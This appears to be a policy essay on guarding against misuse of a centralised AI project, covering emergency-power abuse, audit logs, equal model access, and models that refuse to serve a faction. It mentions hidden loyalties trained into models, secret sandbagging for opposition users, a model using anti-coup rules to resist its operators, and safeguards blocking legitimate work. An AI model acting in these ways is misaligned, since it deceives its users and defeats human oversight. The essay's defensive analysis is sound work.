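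About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, so researchers can compare what governments do under different rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2021), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, compared 853 declared emergencies with what the country's constitution allowed. They classed 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. In some cases the government had no right to declare the emergency, and in others it broke the rules while the emergency lasted or kept it going past the legal limit.

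Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies that followed political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those that followed natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where the constitution allowed them on more grounds. In the 2022 journal version, Bjørnskov and colleagues report that unlawful emergencies were more common where a second chamber had to approve an emergency.

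The last result doesn't show that a second vote encourages abuse, because a government that skips a required vote in an emergency breaks the law, while one in a country with no such requirement can legally act without a vote. Someone judging a hold should therefore ask what leaders did with their powers, as well as whether they followed the procedure.

By May 2020, about half the world's governments had declared an emergency over the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies this time. The risk was higher where the constitution gave governments more freedom in an emergency and, surprisingly, where the rule of law was better, perhaps because governments there had more rules to break. A democratic government with good courts is therefore not a sufficient safeguard for an AI project.

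Bjørnskov and Voigt have also tested whether emergency powers save lives, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries that suffered natural disasters between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six features. Three measured how easily a government could declare an emergency, and three measured what it gained, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the press. They then estimated how the scores related to the number of deaths, allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population, type of government and other differences.

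More people died where constitutions gave governments more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. Overall, how easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths. Governments with more to gain from declaring one also abused people's physical rights more after serious disasters.

Bjørnskov and Voigt treat these effects as causal, but that is doubtful because the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves did the damage, it should have been worse when governments could use them. Countries with generous emergency powers in their constitutions may also have governments that handle disasters badly for other reasons. The study is still good evidence against assuming that wider powers help a government deal with danger.

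In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency than at other times. If the risk were otherwise 4 percent a year, it would rise to 7 percent. Some of that increase may come from the crises that led to the emergencies, since a war or an economic collapse can damage a democracy even if the government takes no special powers.

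Time limits fail when a government controls parliament, as happened in Hungary. On 30 March 2020, parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* traces successive Hungarian emergencies since 2015, over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine. They sometimes overlapped and often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis.

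The Israel Democracy Institute compared Hungary with South Korea, India, Venezuela and Turkey, and found that emergency measures had sped up the erosion of democracy in all five. It chose countries where democracy had already declined, so the comparison cannot show how often emergencies have this effect. The institute says that emergencies need not erode democracy. It also found that governments used other laws and decrees to similar effect without declaring an emergency. After their emergency powers expired, leaders of an AI project could use contracts or security classifications in the same way. The expiry rule should therefore cover what officials may do to companies, staff and critics, whichever law they cite.

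South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law, which the constitution allows a majority to do without the president's agreement. Crowds had gathered outside, parliamentary staff resisted, and some of the security forces hesitated, which AI systems trained to obey the president might not have done.

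A survey of emergency rules on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, found no strong evidence that constitutional safeguards can prevent abuse. Mexico has declared an emergency only once, in 1942, while Egypt has spent long periods under emergency rule despite having safeguards. These safeguards seem to help mainly where someone outside the government can enforce them.

### A written list of permitted uses

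Leaders can do a great deal of harm before a time limit expires, so a hold also needs limits on how they may use the models until then. The simplest is a statutory list of permitted internal uses, which might include alignment research, testing, defence of the project's own computers and a few named public services. Any other use would need the legislature's consent.

The list would mainly stop leaders from using the models for campaigns, lawsuits against critics and hunts for leakers. Forethought suggests limits on the project itself, such as restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits would stop the project from using its wealth to do what it could no longer do with its models.

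Software could refuse requests outside the list, and an inspector general could check the doubtful ones. Suppose staff and models make a million requests a day, ten of which break the rules. Suppose also that a filter catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one permitted request in a thousand. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and ten inspectors could check every flagged request if each reviewed about 100 a day. If the number of requests grew a thousandfold, the project would need about 10,000 inspectors, or AI systems to do the checking. Those AI systems would have to come from outside the project, because its own models might share a hidden loyalty.

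The list is most likely to fail through vague wording. An entry for "national security" could cover almost anything, and a study of how models persuade voters could serve safety research or an election campaign. The security risk is small. Rivals would learn roughly what the government uses its models for, though a few entries could stay in a secret annex that legislators had approved.

### Records that more than one branch can open

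A ban on campaign work does little if nobody can find out who requested such work. The project should log every request to its strongest models, every training run, and every change of permissions. Staff of the legislature and the courts should hold copies that the executive cannot delete.

The logs can be hard to falsify even if outsiders do not read them. For each entry, a program computes a short fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. If the project sends the latest fingerprint to a court and a legislative office every hour, either can later prove it if someone rewrites the log. The contents can stay encrypted until a judge or a legislative committee has a reason to open them.

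This would help expose political use and show whether a dismissed employee had broken a rule. It would expose secret scaling only if the logs were complete, because leaders could run a model on computers that recorded nothing. Inspectors should therefore compare the log with the work the chips could have done. If a project has a million chips and the log accounts for 92 percent of their time, the equivalent of 80,000 chips needs an explanation. Those chips may have been idle, which electricity readings could help confirm.

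The logs would contain many of the project's secrets, and each extra copy would give spies another target. Encryption and split keys reduce that danger, but some people outside the executive must be able to read the logs, which would offer no protection if the executive could veto every request to open them.

### Equal access for courts, legislators and the opposition

Even a government that sticks to its list would keep an advantage over its opponents, so courts, both sides of the legislature and the main opposition parties should be able to use the same models for comparable work.

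To make access equal, the statute should divide up computing power as well as provide logins, because a minister with 10,000 copies of a model can do far more than an opposition party with ten. Opposition users need privacy, or the government could read their plans in their requests. They also need proof that they have the same model as the government. Independent technicians could compare a fingerprint of the weights on each system and give both versions the same tasks to see whether one had hidden instructions to perform badly.

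The United States already gives some organisations early access to frontier models. Executive Order 14,409 lets the government and companies choose "trusted partners", and the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that agencies make those designations internally. One proposal it presents would have agencies publish their criteria and add independent assessment. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 essay, raises the same concern about companies. It accepts that the company in question acted responsibly, but objects that one private institution was distributing strategic capability by its own criteria. Leaders of a consolidated project could similarly leave out their opponents without formally refusing them access.

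The legislature could enforce equal access by automatically suspending the executive's own access whenever the opposition loses theirs. This would work faster than a complaint to the courts. If a government cut off its opponents a week before an election, the courts might not rule against it until a month after the vote.

More users bring more security risk. If each account has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised each year, going from 100 accounts to 2,000 raises the yearly chance of at least one breach from about 10 percent to about 86 percent. An intruder could misuse the model until somebody noticed but would not get the weights. Keeping the terminals in guarded rooms would lower the risk further.

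### A small gap between internal and public models

Journalists, companies, local governments and independent researchers, as well as courts and parties, need capable models to resist a government that has them. *AI 2040* makes limiting the gap between internal and public models one of its near-term recommendations, and even a critic who objected to much of the plan welcomed that idea.

A hold should make it easier to close the gap between the project's internal models and its public ones, because the internal models stop getting stronger while the public ones catch up. The law could require the project, after using a model internally for six months, to either offer the public a comparable one or cut its own use back to safety research. Leaders who called a model too dangerous to share would then have to give up most of its benefits. Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt a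 single project's models and compete to sell access to them. That would make it harder for the project to choose which customers got good service.

Independent assessors would have to measure the gap between the public model and the internal one, and test scores alone could mislead them. The public model might match the internal one on every test but cost so much that few people could use it. Its safeguards might also block legitimate work, as Anthropic's new classifier sometimes did. The assessors should also compare prices, refusals and the number of copies that people inside and outside the project can run.

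Of these limits, this one poses the greatest risk to security. A model that helps a small town defend its computers may also help a criminal attack them, and one that can design vaccines may help someone design a pathogen. The six-month rule lets leaders withhold such a model, but outsiders are weaker for as long as it is withheld. If the project released the model through a monitored service instead of publishing the weights, it could cut off anyone who misused it.

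### Publishing how the models are trained

Outsiders can use a model without knowing whether someone trained it to favour its makers. *AI 2040* proposes making AI research public while governments control the large computer clusters and keep the model weights from spreading. Researchers around the world could then look for flaws in the methods, and a project's leaders would find it harder to build a secret lead in knowledge.

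Critics of the scenario replied that a published discovery might let somebody build a dangerous model on hardware so modest that no inspector would find it. Nobody could make the discovery secret again. Supporters think most improvements in algorithms depend on large amounts of computing power, so publishing them would do little to help a small group. Nobody knows which side is right, and a single discovery could change the answer.

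To find a hidden loyalty, outsiders mainly need to know what behaviour the training rewarded, what instructions and data the developers used, and what tests they ran. They have less need to know how to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power. A project could therefore publish the information about behaviour promptly and delay the methods that save computing power. Some methods would belong in both groups, and assessors could decide the disputed cases.

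Auditors would have to compare what the project published with its training logs, since leaders could leave out a secret final stage of training. Leaders could also publish a description too general for anyone to reproduce the training. Outside laboratories could try the methods on smaller models, but those tests would not reveal a loyalty added only to the largest model.

### Models that refuse to serve a faction

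The instructions that set a model's goals can forbid loyalty to particular people. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought gives the example of a rule against loyalty to any single person or country. In a national project, the rule would also need to cover political parties and groups of officials, such as the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*.

Such a rule tries to make AI systems hesitate, much as the South Korean security forces did. A model might refuse to help cancel an election, spy on legislators or hide a training run from inspectors, even if a president ordered it. This could stop a leader from replacing reluctant officials with AI systems that obey.

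Having the model refuse unlawful orders fails as a safeguard if someone secretly retrains the model or gives it false information about what is lawful. A leader who has captured the courts could also get around it by making an order formally legal. Auditors should therefore test the models actually in use, and changes to the models' instructions should need consent from outside the executive.

Letting a model refuse orders that appear to be part of a coup also creates a security risk. A foreign agent might persuade the model that a genuine order to block a cyberattack was part of a coup. A misaligned model might also use the rule as an excuse to resist its operators. The model's instructions should therefore let it decline to help, but never let it resist a shutdown or seize control to prevent a coup. Any authorised person should always be able to stop the model.

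### A checklist for a proposed hold

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a centralised project respect its checks once it had huge power. No rule can guarantee that, but a proposal can give other people control of the safeguards before the hold begins. The following questions test whether a proposal does this.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| When do the limits on leaders take effect? | Officials will write them after the hold has started |
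| What do leaders keep if every vote fails? | Exclusive access, secrecy or emergency powers, as well as the ban |
| Does the person who declares the hold gain power from it? | The same office declares the hold and controls the models |
| How do renewals work? | A bare majority can renew forever, or a new declaration restarts the clock |
| What may insiders use the models for? | The list has a broad entry, such as "national security", that leaders interpret themselves |
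| Who can open the records, and how do they know the records are complete? | The executive holds the only copy, or nobody checks the logs against the chips |
| Can the opposition use the same model, with comparable computing power and in private? | The government chooses the users or can read their requests |
| What happens when leaders call a model too dangerous to share? | Their own use continues unchanged |
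| Can outsiders check how the models were trained and whom they obey? | The project publishes only a summary, or auditors see a different model |
| What do leaders lose if they break a rule, and who can take it from them? | Every penalty needs their own cooperation |
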